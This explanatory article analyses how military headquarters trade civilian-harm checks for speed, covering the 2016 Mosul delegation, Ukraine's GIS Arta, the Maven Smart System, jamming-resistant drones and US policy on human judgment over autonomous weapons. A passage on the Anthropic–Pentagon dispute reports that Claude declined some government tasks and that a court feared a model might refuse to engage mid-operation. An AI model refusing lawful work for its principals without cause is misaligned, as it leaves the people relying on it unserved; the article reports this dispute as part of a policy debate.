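A hypothetical headquarters receives 60 targets an hour, and each one needs a collateral damage estimate, a legal review and an approval. Four analysts each take 12 minutes per estimate, so they finish 20 an hour. Two lawyers each take 5 minutes per target, so they review 24 an hour. One approver takes 3 minutes per target and can approve 20 an hour.

After an hour the headquarters has cleared about 20 targets and 40 are waiting. Even if no more arrive, the last of them will wait another two hours. If 60 more arrive every hour, the queue grows by 40 an hour, and after three hours a new target faces a six-hour wait. A rocket launcher will have driven off long before then, so the review protects civilians only by preventing the strike. A fixed target will still be there, but people may have entered the yard in the hours since a picture showed it empty.

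Suppose the commander exempts the 40 targets in open country from the estimate and the legal review, and lets three subordinate commanders approve strikes in his place. The analysts and lawyers can then finish the 20 targets near civilians within the hour. All 60 targets are cleared, but the 40 in open country get only one human check, a subordinate commander's approval, instead of three.

Neither change would have worked alone. Without the exemption, the analysts would still finish only 20 estimates an hour for the three approvers, and with the exemption but only one approver, he would still clear 20 targets an hour while the rest waited. Commanders who remove one bottleneck soon run into the next, so they have a reason to cut several checks together.

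The new arrangement has no spare capacity either. If 25 of the next 60 targets lie near houses, five have to wait, and somebody will be tempted to label a farmstead "open country". Whoever applies that label now does the work of the analyst and the lawyer. If one in 20 of those labels is wrong, two of the 40 exempted strikes each hour will land near people nobody has counted.

### Fewer decisions for senior commanders

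Moving approval to lower ranks avoids the wait for one busy general but gives up his wider view. According to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, in a passage quoted by The Cipher Brief, senior commanders probably understand the campaign better, so they can better judge what a strike would achieve, and they have more resources for extra precautions. A battalion commander may want to strike a bridge without knowing that his own army will need it next week, and he may have no second drone to check the target. His soldiers may also be under fire while he decides.

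Raising the casualty cut-off value works in a similar way, but only for strikes that the staff expects to kill civilians. In the air war against the Islamic State, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, at first decided how much risk to civilians was acceptable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that this power passed to the commander of the task force fighting the war, or his deputy. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) dates the change to the autumn of 2015 and adds that the campaign came to allow more civilian deaths. The power was delegated partly because fleeting targets could escape while staffs waited for an answer from above. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2016), citing a USA Today report, puts the new limit at ten expected civilian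 deaths.

When the cut-off for expected civilian deaths is raised, fewer strikes get a second opinion on whether the harm is excessive. Any cut-off also depends entirely on the forecast of those deaths. If the staff expects none because nobody knows there are families in a cellar, the strike meets even a limit of zero.

A commander can save still more time by approving a class of targets in advance. Martin and Crooks, in Fires, describe how a division publishes three documents for each day of fighting: a list of the targets most worth hitting, a matrix of how to attack them, and selection standards. Such standards typically state how accurate and how recent a detection must be before anyone may fire on it. Once the commander has approved these documents, troops can fire on an enemy launcher without asking him again if the detection meets the standards. They may therefore make a strike he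 would have stopped, such as one on a launcher parked beside a clinic.

Approval by class can also develop out of habit. Colonel Steve Warren, the coalition's spokesman, explained in Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016) that higher headquarters would repeatedly see the same type of target and then delegate authority for it. This is sensible if the earlier reviews found few problems. But familiarity with a type of target is a limited guide to the danger to civilians, which usually depends on the target's location.

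### Less scrutiny of each target

Declaring a force hostile lets soldiers attack its members without waiting for them to commit a hostile act. It also removes a safeguard against misidentification. A farmer whom soldiers mistake for a fighter usually survives under a conduct-based rule because he never attacks anyone, but under a status-based rule the mistake alone can get him killed.

How often that happens depends largely on the enemy. *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey, 2025) compares the 2003 invasion of Iraq with the early fighting in Afghanistan. Iraq's regular forces wore uniforms, used military equipment and mostly stayed away from civilian areas, so US troops could readily tell them apart from civilians. Fedayeen Saddam, a paramilitary force, fought without uniforms and were harder to identify. In Afghanistan the enemy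 had no uniforms, and US forces relied more on perceived hostile acts to identify them. These judgments could be wrong. In July 2002 an American gunship whose crew had seen ground fire struck a wedding gathering.

Improving the written rules may not help much here. A Pentagon review of civilian casualties between 2015 and 2017 concluded that the guidance on positive identification was sufficient and did not add to the risk. But according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon review of civilian casualties resulting from United States operations*, two members of the study group noted that misidentification remained a main cause of civilian casualties. Both findings can be true because a crew can follow a sound procedure and still misread what it sees.

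Exempting open terrain from detailed damage estimates saves a lot of work. In the invented example, it frees eight hours of analysts' time for every hour of fighting. This cut seems the easiest to defend because most strikes in empty country endanger few civilians, but civilians can move into those areas during a battle. During the battle for Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, nearly 900,000 civilians fled between October 2016 and the end of June 2017, according to CIVIC and InterAction's *Protection of Civilians in Mosul* (2017). Families fleeing such a battle may be on a road or in a field that an earlier population map marks as empty. Checking a recent image would catch many of these cases with far less work than a full estimate.

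### Less coordination with friendly forces

Armies also draw lines and boxes on the map to show where units may fire without further coordination. A free-fire area is the most permissive kind. Gunners don't have to call neighbouring units before firing into it, which endangers any friendly patrol that has strayed in or stayed too long. Martin and Crooks therefore want a deliberate handover when a division passes responsibility for an area to one of its brigades, with the division telling the brigade which friendly troops are still inside. The name "free-fire" misleads people about civilians. The order waives only coordination between friendly units, and gunners must still give everyone else in the area the minimum protection the law requires.

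Clearing the airspace is harder, especially for counterfire, which is artillery fire at enemy guns that have just fired. The enemy battery may move within minutes, and the shells have to cross airspace that friendly helicopters, drones and jets are using. *The Counterfire Conundrum* (Arrol, 2021) describes how three US Army lieutenant colonels spent a week advising a division's artillery commander and his staff on the safe use of airspace. The commander then told them in a video conference that he would fire even if he violated an air coordination area, a block of sky reserved to keep aircraft safe from ground fire, because he knew no other way to hit the enemy guns in time. He said he could either shoot with some risk or not shoot at all, since late fire wasted ammunition and exposed his own guns.

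Some of the lieutenant colonels first thought the artilleryman had missed the point of the week's training. If the Air Force lost crews to American shells, its commander might stop trusting the division to manage its own airspace. Arrol, who led the Army team that gives this kind of training, came to think the artilleryman understood the risk better than most.

Arrol argues that neither choice is safe. Firing without regard to aircraft moves most of the risk to the air force, while holding fire leaves all of it with the ground troops. He doubts that a commander can properly work out which choice has the smaller expected loss. The commander would have to multiply the chance of hitting an aircraft by the aircraft's value and do the same for the ground unit that the enemy battery threatens, but nobody knows what an aircraft or a battalion would have been worth later in the war. Arrol also rejects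 the gunners' old saying "big sky, little bullet", which treats a collision as too unlikely to worry about. In his view, the services should first reduce the chance of a collision until the harm that further measures would do to the mission outweighs their benefit, and accept only the risk that remains.

Most of the measures he proposes are taken before the shooting starts. Units plan airspace as carefully as ground movement, and controllers keep aircraft away from areas where an artillery duel is likely. Staffs rehearse opening and closing blocks of airspace. Guns can sometimes move forward for a raid, which avoids long-range shots that several air control agencies would have to clear.

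The 1st Armored Division's artillery tried this approach in the exercise Warfighter 21-04, after several weeks of training with air controllers. Its counterfire in the lower airspace was significantly faster than the historical average. Crews fired whenever the computer showed no boundary violation, so software replaced a person's decision. The result supports Arrol's claim that preparation can make fires faster, although he gives no times, and an exercise cannot show how many aircraft would be lost in a real battle. His comparison also covers only aircrew and ground troops, so a commander who accepts it still has to judge separately what the shells will do to people living near the enemy guns.

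### The Mosul delegation of December 2016

By December 2016 Iraqi forces had been fighting the Islamic State inside Mosul for about two months. Casualties were high, and some front lines had not moved for weeks. On 26 December Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the US-led coalition, ordered more of his troops forward and let some advisers call in airstrikes without going through the coalition's "strike cell" in Baghdad. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Campaign for Mosul* (2017) describes advisers moving from Iraqi divisions down to brigades and battalions.

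Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017) describes how an Iraqi brigadier under mortar fire telephoned his American adviser, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, with the mortar's rough location. Browning then phoned colleagues at a nearby base and asked them to find the mortar from the air and destroy it. He said that such a request previously "would have gone through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad".

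Besides passing messages, the staff in Baghdad had given aircraft information about the target area, confirmed that the enemy was there and made recommendations about the strike, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iraq Airstrike Vetting Changes Raise Concerns* (2017). Without them, a strike could go ahead with less information about civilians, less verification of the target and less advice on which weapon to use. Trained air controllers still had to clear each strike.

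Public accounts differ on what else changed. The Pentagon denied any loosening of the rules of engagement. The Washington Times (2017) reported that lower-level commanders could now authorise strikes that had previously gone to Townsend and other senior leaders for approval. That change would have removed a second check, in addition to the review. Townsend called the changes minor, and the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that he would not describe them because they were classified.

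Iraqi forces advanced faster after the order and lost relatively few men in the first days of the attack on western Mosul, which was much of what the coalition had wanted. In The Cipher Brief's *Trump Policy Change Increases Efficiency Fight*, Jack Keane, a retired American general, also credited delegation with making operations more effective. But the advisers had moved closer to the front at the same time, so quicker approval was not the only possible cause.

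Civilian deaths also rose. Airwars, a London group that tracks reports of civilian harm, found that about 65 per cent of all the deaths it had recorded since 2014 occurred in a single year, according to The Intercept's *Civilian Casualties Soared in Iraq and Syria in 2017* (2018). The coalition was also bombing more heavily. It dropped just under 5,700 bombs in November and December 2016 and more than 7,000 in the next two months, an increase of roughly a quarter, so more civilians would probably have died even if every strike had gone through the old review.

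Casualties relative to the number of strikes would be a better measure. Larry Lewis, who led the CNA study of civilian harm and gave evidence to the British parliament in 2018, writes in *Lesson from Mosul and Raqqa* that the rate of civilian casualties rose over time in both cities, especially in Mosul. He does not attribute the rise to Townsend's order. Keane, citing the Institute for the Study of War, saw no spike in Iraq.

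The underlying counts of civilian casualties are poor. In March 2017 the coalition acknowledged 220 civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria since 2014, while Airwars counted 2,700 deaths. By the end of September the coalition's figure had reached 735 deaths. CIVIC and InterAction found no comprehensive public estimate for Mosul that separates deaths caused by the coalition, the Iraqi forces and the Islamic State. Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues cite 21 cases from Afghanistan in 2010, and in 19 of them ground investigations found civilian casualties that assessments of aerial video had missed.

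Even perfect counts of civilian deaths would not establish their cause, because the battle changed at the same time as the approval procedure. The fighting moved into crowded districts, the tempo rose, and Islamic State fighters used residents as human shields, all of which Human Rights Watch lists as possible causes. Scharpf (2018) reports that most experts do not think city fighting fully explains the deaths, and he considers the authority that the Trump administration gave its generals another possible explanation. Delegating that authority may well have led to more civilian deaths, since it removed people who checked for civilians, but none of these sources isolates its effect.

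The deadliest known strike of the battle went through a full set of checks, so it is a poor example of the delegation's dangers. On 17 March 2017 the coalition bombed a building in the al-Jadidah district to kill two snipers. Operation Inherent Resolve (2017), the coalition's own command, found that a secondary explosion brought the building down and killed 101 civilians sheltering inside and four next door, with 36 more unaccounted for. According to CENTCOM, two levels of Iraqi commanders approved the request, and an Iraqi air controller planned the strike with coalition advisers. A strike cell in Erbil, under an officer with target engagement authority, then reviewed the intelligence, past reports of civilians in the area and the choice of weapon.

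Lewis notes that the coalition did not know civilians were in the building, though local people did. A man who had sheltered there told Human Rights Watch that about 140 people had crowded in by 15 March, so many that he moved his family out. Another reviewer with the same reports would probably also have approved the strike.

### Ukraine's shared artillery software

Ukraine's artillery uses software to do what Browning did with two phone calls. GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program, collects target locations from drones, observers and radars and offers each one to guns, mortars or launchers within range, much as a ride-hailing service offers a passenger to nearby drivers. An observer no longer has to send the target up to a headquarters that chooses a battery and sends down the order.

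Press reports in 2022 put the sensor-to-shooter time, from detecting a target to firing at it, at about one minute with the program and about 20 minutes without it. These are wartime claims, not trial results. If the clock starts only when someone enters a confirmed target, the one-minute figure leaves out the time spent confirming it.

The protection lost by cutting those 19 minutes depends on what the headquarters did in that time. If its officers only matched targets to guns, the main new risks are that two batteries fire at the same target or that shells fall on a friendly patrol. If one of them also checked whether civilians lived nearby, the observer or the battery commander now has to do that. Often nobody lives nearby on the thinly populated stretches of the front, but under the same arrangement in a city, far more would depend on the observer's judgment.

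### Which cuts time pressure forces

Checks sometimes grow as fighting intensifies, as they did in Iraq in 2005. US troops at checkpoints and in convoys were shooting civilians they mistook for attackers, so the headquarters made units report every such case, looked for common risk factors and shared what it learned with the troops. Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues report that such shootings had fallen by 2006. In Afghanistan in early 2011, Lewis found that several types of operation were becoming more dangerous to civilians. Commanders adjusted them and the trend quickly reversed.

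Both wars were counterinsurgencies, so they do not prove that a force could do the same against a peer. They do help to distinguish checks that commanders drop because nobody can finish them before the target leaves or the enemy fires again from checks whose loss time pressure cannot explain. For example, reviewing a month's civilian deaths for patterns does not delay a strike on a mortar, yet Lewis found no such monitoring and adjustment in Mosul or Raqqa while the rate of civilian harm was rising.

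Airwars (2018) records that senior coalition commanders repeatedly called civilian harm in the two cities inevitable. Some of it surely was, because fighters used residents as shields. But Townsend also wanted both battles over within six months, and the Iraqi and American leadership had reasons for haste, including fear of a humanitarian crisis in western Mosul and of infighting among their partners. Those may have been good reasons, but commanders could have chosen a slower battle with more review.

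The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows the same mixture in a war between states. An independent assessment cited by Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues found that thousands of civilians were killed or injured in three weeks, many of them by cluster munitions. It judged the pre-planned attacks relatively effective at limiting casualties. Its main concern was hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders in cities. A leader who may leave a house within the hour puts the staff under time pressure, but the commander can let him go. That would do the commander's force far less harm than letting an enemy battery continue to shell his troops.

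Many shortages in battle also result from peacetime decisions. In the invented headquarters, once three officers can approve strikes, eight more analysts and three more lawyers would allow all 60 targets to pass all three checks. The commander has to cut checks because he cannot produce eleven trained people during the battle, but the army chose how many to train. US commanders did find extra resources during the fighting in Baghdad's Sadr City in 2008. A brigade built a wall that cut insurgents off from their firing positions, and it received an unusual amount of air support, which made precise strikes possible in a crowded district.

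Jamming can leave commanders with little choice about cutting checks. *Fighting Today's Peer/Near-Peer Fight with Today's Technology*, a staff college paper by three US Air Force officers, Phillips, Taylor and Vincent, argues that China could make central control too cumbersome to use without blocking every link, by corrupting enough data and slowing enough channels. The usual answer is to hand control to forward headquarters, but the paper warns that the enemy may cut those off as well. A unit that loses contact then has only the authority it received beforehand, so its commander has to decide while the link still works which targets it may attack alone and which it must let go.

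## Handing steps of a strike to software

An army that cannot train more analysts in the middle of a battle can give some of the analysts' work to software. The main US program for this is Maven Smart System. It shows reports from satellites, drones and radars on one map, and officers can choose a target, pick a weapon and order the strike on the same screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence (AI) to its forces. The system's main contractor is the software company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, more than 20,000 people reportedly used it in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, which would mean about 80,000 a year later.

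### From a satellite picture to a fire order

A satellite may photograph a rocket launcher under the trees beside a farm, but without software, perhaps nobody would ever look at the picture. In 2022 an executive of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Computer-vision software, which learns from pictures that people have labelled, can do the first search. Maven's software draws a yellow box around a possible target and suggests what the object is, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label.

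The analyst is needed because even a good detector raises many false alarms when real targets are rare. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*, General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that algorithms in Army experiments could reach about 98.8 per cent accuracy. By comparison, a Cold War tank gunner counted as ready for battle if he could tell friend from foe on 80 per cent of his flash cards. If software that was 98.8 per cent accurate on both launchers and trucks examined 100 launchers and 9,900 trucks, it would find about 99 of the launchers but also label about 119 trucks as launchers. More than half of the vehicles it labelled as launchers would be trucks.

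Accuracy can also be much lower than that. In earlier tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. Its training pictures showed mostly deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. The system has improved a great deal since 2024, according to CSIS, but changing conditions remain a problem for any detector. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes soldiers who saw the software perform worse as the weather shifted and told the developers, who improved it. The corps and the developers worked in 90-day cycles, and an enemy can change his camouflage much faster than that.

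Once an analyst has confirmed the launcher, Maven lets the staff compare the picture with other information about the place. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. Analysts had previously moved between separate systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says they spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Merging the sources is probably the easiest step to hand over, since it gives people more time for judgement. But it can also make weak evidence look strong. A drone image and an intelligence report written from that image may appear on the map as two separate signs of a launcher.

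Public accounts are less clear about how much of a role software plays in ranking targets. The 18th Airborne developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which staffs narrowed possible targets to the lawful ones and then ranked them. Probasco says the software helps soldiers identify and choose targets. Newer versions include large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A former technology chief of the program says these can go through thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. If a staff has time to examine only 50 of 500 detections, the ranking, whether done by people or software, determines which 450 go unexamined.

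Maven's role in choosing weapons is better documented. When an officer selects the launcher, the program proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer then chooses one, using a screen that also shows the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. The law of war requires him to take feasible precautions for civilians when he chooses a weapon, but a list sorted by speed can steer him toward a faster weapon that puts them at greater risk. For example, a large rocket might arrive in two minutes, while a small missile that would spare the farmhouse takes six. If the launcher will stay for ten minutes, the missile is the better choice, even though it is second on the list.

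The software then sends the strike request to the people who must approve it and passes the target to a firing unit. In MeriTalk (2024), General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps said that Scarlet Dragon began as an exercise in finding targets with AI and sending them digitally to a shooter. After the strike, analysts use Maven to examine and record the damage.

People therefore still confirm the label, choose the target and weapon, approve the strike and fire, but they increasingly start from the software's proposal. An analyst who once had to find the launcher now has to decide whether the software has drawn its yellow box around the right object. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes the analyst less likely to disagree.

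The military lawyer's role is less clear. Murray, who always had a lawyer beside him at the map board in Afghanistan and Iraq, expected few chances to consult one in a faster war. He raised the problem at a conference on the law of future war, and neither he nor the speakers after him had a solution. A program can flag a target within a set distance of a hospital, but the law gives no formula for deciding whether the deaths of a farmer's family would be excessive compared with the loss of one launcher.

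### How much time the software saves

The Army tested the faster process in Project Convergence, a series of trials that began in 2020. Software detected possible targets in satellite images, and the data reached artillery batteries in tens of seconds, whereas the usual call for fire takes tens of minutes. A person approved each computer-generated order before it went to the guns. The times are orders of magnitude given by Murray, who was describing his own command's trial. They suggest that an army can keep human approval and still make the process much faster.

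Keeping that approval may become harder as the other steps speed up. Suppose the staff needs 20 minutes to process a target by hand, or 20 seconds with software, and a person then reviews it for two minutes. The review takes up 9 per cent of the total time by hand and 86 per cent with software, so any officer who wants to save more time will look at the review next. A commander could also use the saved time for checking. If the launcher will drive off after ten minutes, the manual process is too slow even without a review, whereas the automated one leaves more than nine minutes for a person to study the farm.

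The most widely quoted figures on staffing come from Probasco's study. Using Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. Probasco and her colleagues interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. The comparison concerns efficiency, so it does not show how often either group chose the wrong target. The corps also worked in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, where no civilians were sheltering.

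Newer figures come from real operations but are harder to interpret. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That is about 42 an hour. Staffs can prepare many target files before a planned war, so the rate of strikes on the first day does not show how quickly people reviewed them. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helped to run the program, said that language models make targeting another five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, that would be a fiftyfold gain, but planners would need to know what the agency timed before relying on that figure to design a headquarters.

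### Seventy-two seconds for each decision

Army leaders hope that firing units will use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, Probasco reports, and she counts both choosing and dismissing a target as a decision. If a cell of 20 people made them all, which she doesn't claim, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds. A staff of 2,000 making the same number of decisions in an hour would have two hours of one person's time for each.

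A reviewer has 72 seconds per target only if all 20 people do nothing but review targets. If half of them are arranging airspace, talking to pilots or repairing a data link, the time falls to 36 seconds, or 18 seconds per reviewer if two people must check each target.

A cell with that average could still divide its time sensibly. If it dismisses 900 of the 1,000 targets in 20 seconds each, it has nine minutes of one person's time for each of the other 100. An enemy launcher that the cell wrongly dismisses stays in action, though somebody may find it again an hour later, while a wrong approval can kill a family. A cell that spends most of its time on the targets it intends to strike will therefore make fewer irreversible mistakes.

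In 36 seconds, a person can catch mistakes that are already visible on the screen. He can see that the box surrounds a hay trailer, or that the village on the map is closer than the software's summary implied. He can't watch a compound for three hours, as the crew did in the bomb-maker strike, or find out whether a telephone has changed hands. He also has no time to find out whether someone elsewhere knows a fact that would stop the attack, as someone did in many of the incidents that Lewis and colleagues studied.

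### Drones that lose their pilot near the target

Commanders choose how much of the work at headquarters to give to software, but enemy jamming can force them to rely on it in small attack drones. The pilot watches the drone's video and sends it commands by radio. As the drone approaches its target, it gets farther from the pilot and closer to any jammer protecting the target. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so if the drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jamming arrives 400 times as strong as the pilot's commands. Just before impact, the drone also flies low, where hills and buildings may block the video. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last stretch, when accuracy matters most.

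Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The pilot marks the target in the video while the link still works. A computer on the drone then follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it. This is much easier than finding a tank, because the computer doesn't need to recognise one. In Ukraine, where both armies jam heavily, manufacturers have fitted small attack drones with such equipment.

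With terminal guidance, a human controls the drone until it locks on to the target, and software steers it the rest of the way. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the jamming is total, the pilot can't turn it away during that time, even if two children come out of a gate. Many commanders will accept this, as they already accept that a gunner can't call back a shell after firing it.

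If the link fails five kilometres from the target, the drone must fly alone for three minutes, and the pilot may not have seen the target. In that case the computer has to search an area and recognise something to attack. A person has approved only the area and the kind of target, and false alarms that an analyst in a headquarters would reject become attacks. The same airframe, camera and processor may serve whether the pilot or the computer picks the target, so an inspector may not be able to tell how much of the strike the operator has handed to software.

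In Ukraine, both sides also resist jamming while keeping the pilot, by flying drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Jammers have no effect on the cable, and the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the moment of impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. Jamming gives an army a strong reason to let drones guide themselves, but over short distances it can use cable and keep a pilot in control instead.

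### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The main US rule on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 directive. Section 1.2(a) requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

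That sentence doesn't require a human in the loop. It covers commanders as well as operators, so a commander might exercise judgement by deciding where a drone may search, for how long and for what, without approving each target. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, said at the time that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. But the directive does impose conditions. Senator Ruben Gallego, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), lists several: weapons must work as intended, operate within a limited area, allow people to stop them and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them.

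Much therefore depends on what officials accept as "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping ambiguities from the 2012 text. The Pentagon reviews weapons that can attack without troops intervening, but it repeatedly declined to say which ones it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Without examples, nobody outside the department can tell how strict the standard is.

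Sources also disagree about whether the standard survived a change of policy in January 2026. A Pentagon memo that month gave priority to faster adoption of AI, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concluded that the memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. But in June the Associated Press still described that requirement as part of the current directive. The requirement was probably still in force, although the memo may have changed how much weight officials gave it.

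### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military revised its joint targeting manual in April 2026, but only the 2018 edition is public. Bloomberg News reviewed the new edition and reported that it has a chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used for weapons, that is a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The manual adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

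When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official meant only present practice, since the chapter is about the future, but then the official was not promising that the practice will last. The statement also leaves open which decisions are "critical". Confirming that a yellow box really surrounds a launcher may not sound critical, but a mistake at that step can change who is killed.

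Another official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive's rule on human judgment doesn't support that reading, and Murray pointed out that some air and missile defences already have automatic firing modes. Murray took a narrower position, that a person must take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human being.

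The new doctrine also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. The doctrine says that AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but Bloomberg found that it does not supply them.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue directive

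On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. By early December no revised directive had appeared in public.

NSPM-11 tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI and to make sure their systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop could satisfy that definition without approving any attack in advance. Commanders stay accountable, but the public text does not require a person to approve each strike. The order also calls for a classified annex, so outsiders may never see all the resulting instructions.

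In a letter to Hegseth objecting to the short deadline, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent weapons from hitting American troops. He warned that the United States could lose access to bases and airspace abroad because of such accidents. An adversary would then have a reason to cause accidents deliberately by tampering with systems that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. His argument should interest even a commander focused mainly on winning, because a rushed weapon can give the enemy a new target.

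Horowitz worries less about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, and he would like Congress to put the human role in decisions on force into law. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process includes "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's phrase from the design of weapons to the planning of strikes, including planning with programs such as Maven. But the bill doesn't define the phrase, so an officer with 36 seconds per target might meet the requirement.

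### Autonomous Warfare Command

While the directive was overdue, Hegseth began planning a headquarters for the weapons it governs. On 30 September 2026 he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under a four-star officer. A memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), requires the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027.

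The command is still a proposal. According to the National Law Review, the president can establish it if he notifies Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Army has already issued its own plan, which calls for autonomous artillery and missile units, among other systems, by the 2028 financial year. The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers integrating forces and industry, building unmanned systems quickly and making them cheap enough to win a long war, but it sets no rule on who approves an attack.

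### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Private companies supply much of this software, which raises the question of whether a supplier may insist on a human check that the military does not want. Anthropic, an American AI company, provided the language model Claude for Maven. In 2026 the Pentagon asked the company to accept a contract allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which excludes its products from military contracts.

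Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth and his officials argue that the government, not a supplier, must decide how to use a tool within the law, and that a model with built-in limits might stop working during an operation. Both sides point to a real danger, since an unreliable model may attack the wrong people and one that refuses a lawful order at the wrong moment may leave troops undefended.

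Courts have split over the government's response. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority noted Claude had already declined some tasks for government users and found it reasonable to fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge argued that Congress had written the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

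The two sides are closer on present practice than their quarrel suggests, since the Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. They disagree about who may decide when that changes. They would also have to agree on what they are restricting. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) raises the complaint that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Most definitions of a human decision would probably cover a drone that flies its last 18 seconds alone towards a tank its pilot has marked, but not one that searches a valley for three minutes and picks its own tank, even if both were made in the same factory.

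## Automatic fire in air and missile defence

Warships and air-defence batteries have been able to fire without waiting for a person since the Cold War, well before drones could pick their own targets on land. Their crews usually make every firing decision themselves in quiet periods, but can switch to automatic fire under heavy missile attack. This is the oldest working case of commanders adjusting human control to the intensity of the fighting, and its failures are unusually well documented.

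### The seconds a crew has

A ship's radar can't detect a missile flying just above the waves until it comes over the horizon. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile hits the ship 90 seconds later.

The crew has much less than 90 seconds to decide. Suppose it wants to destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres away, so that the wreckage doesn't hit the ship. The missile reaches that distance after 80 seconds. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second takes three seconds to fly 3 kilometres, so the crew must launch it by the 77th second. The table shows how much time is left after detection and classification, both for this missile and for one three times as fast. The speeds and times are invented but realistic in scale.

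| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first appearance to impact | 90 s | 30 s |
| Latest moment to launch an interceptor | 77 s | 24 s |
| Detecting and tracking the missile | 10 s | 10 s |
| Working out what it is | 15 s | 15 s |
| Left for a person to decide | 52 s | None: one second too late |

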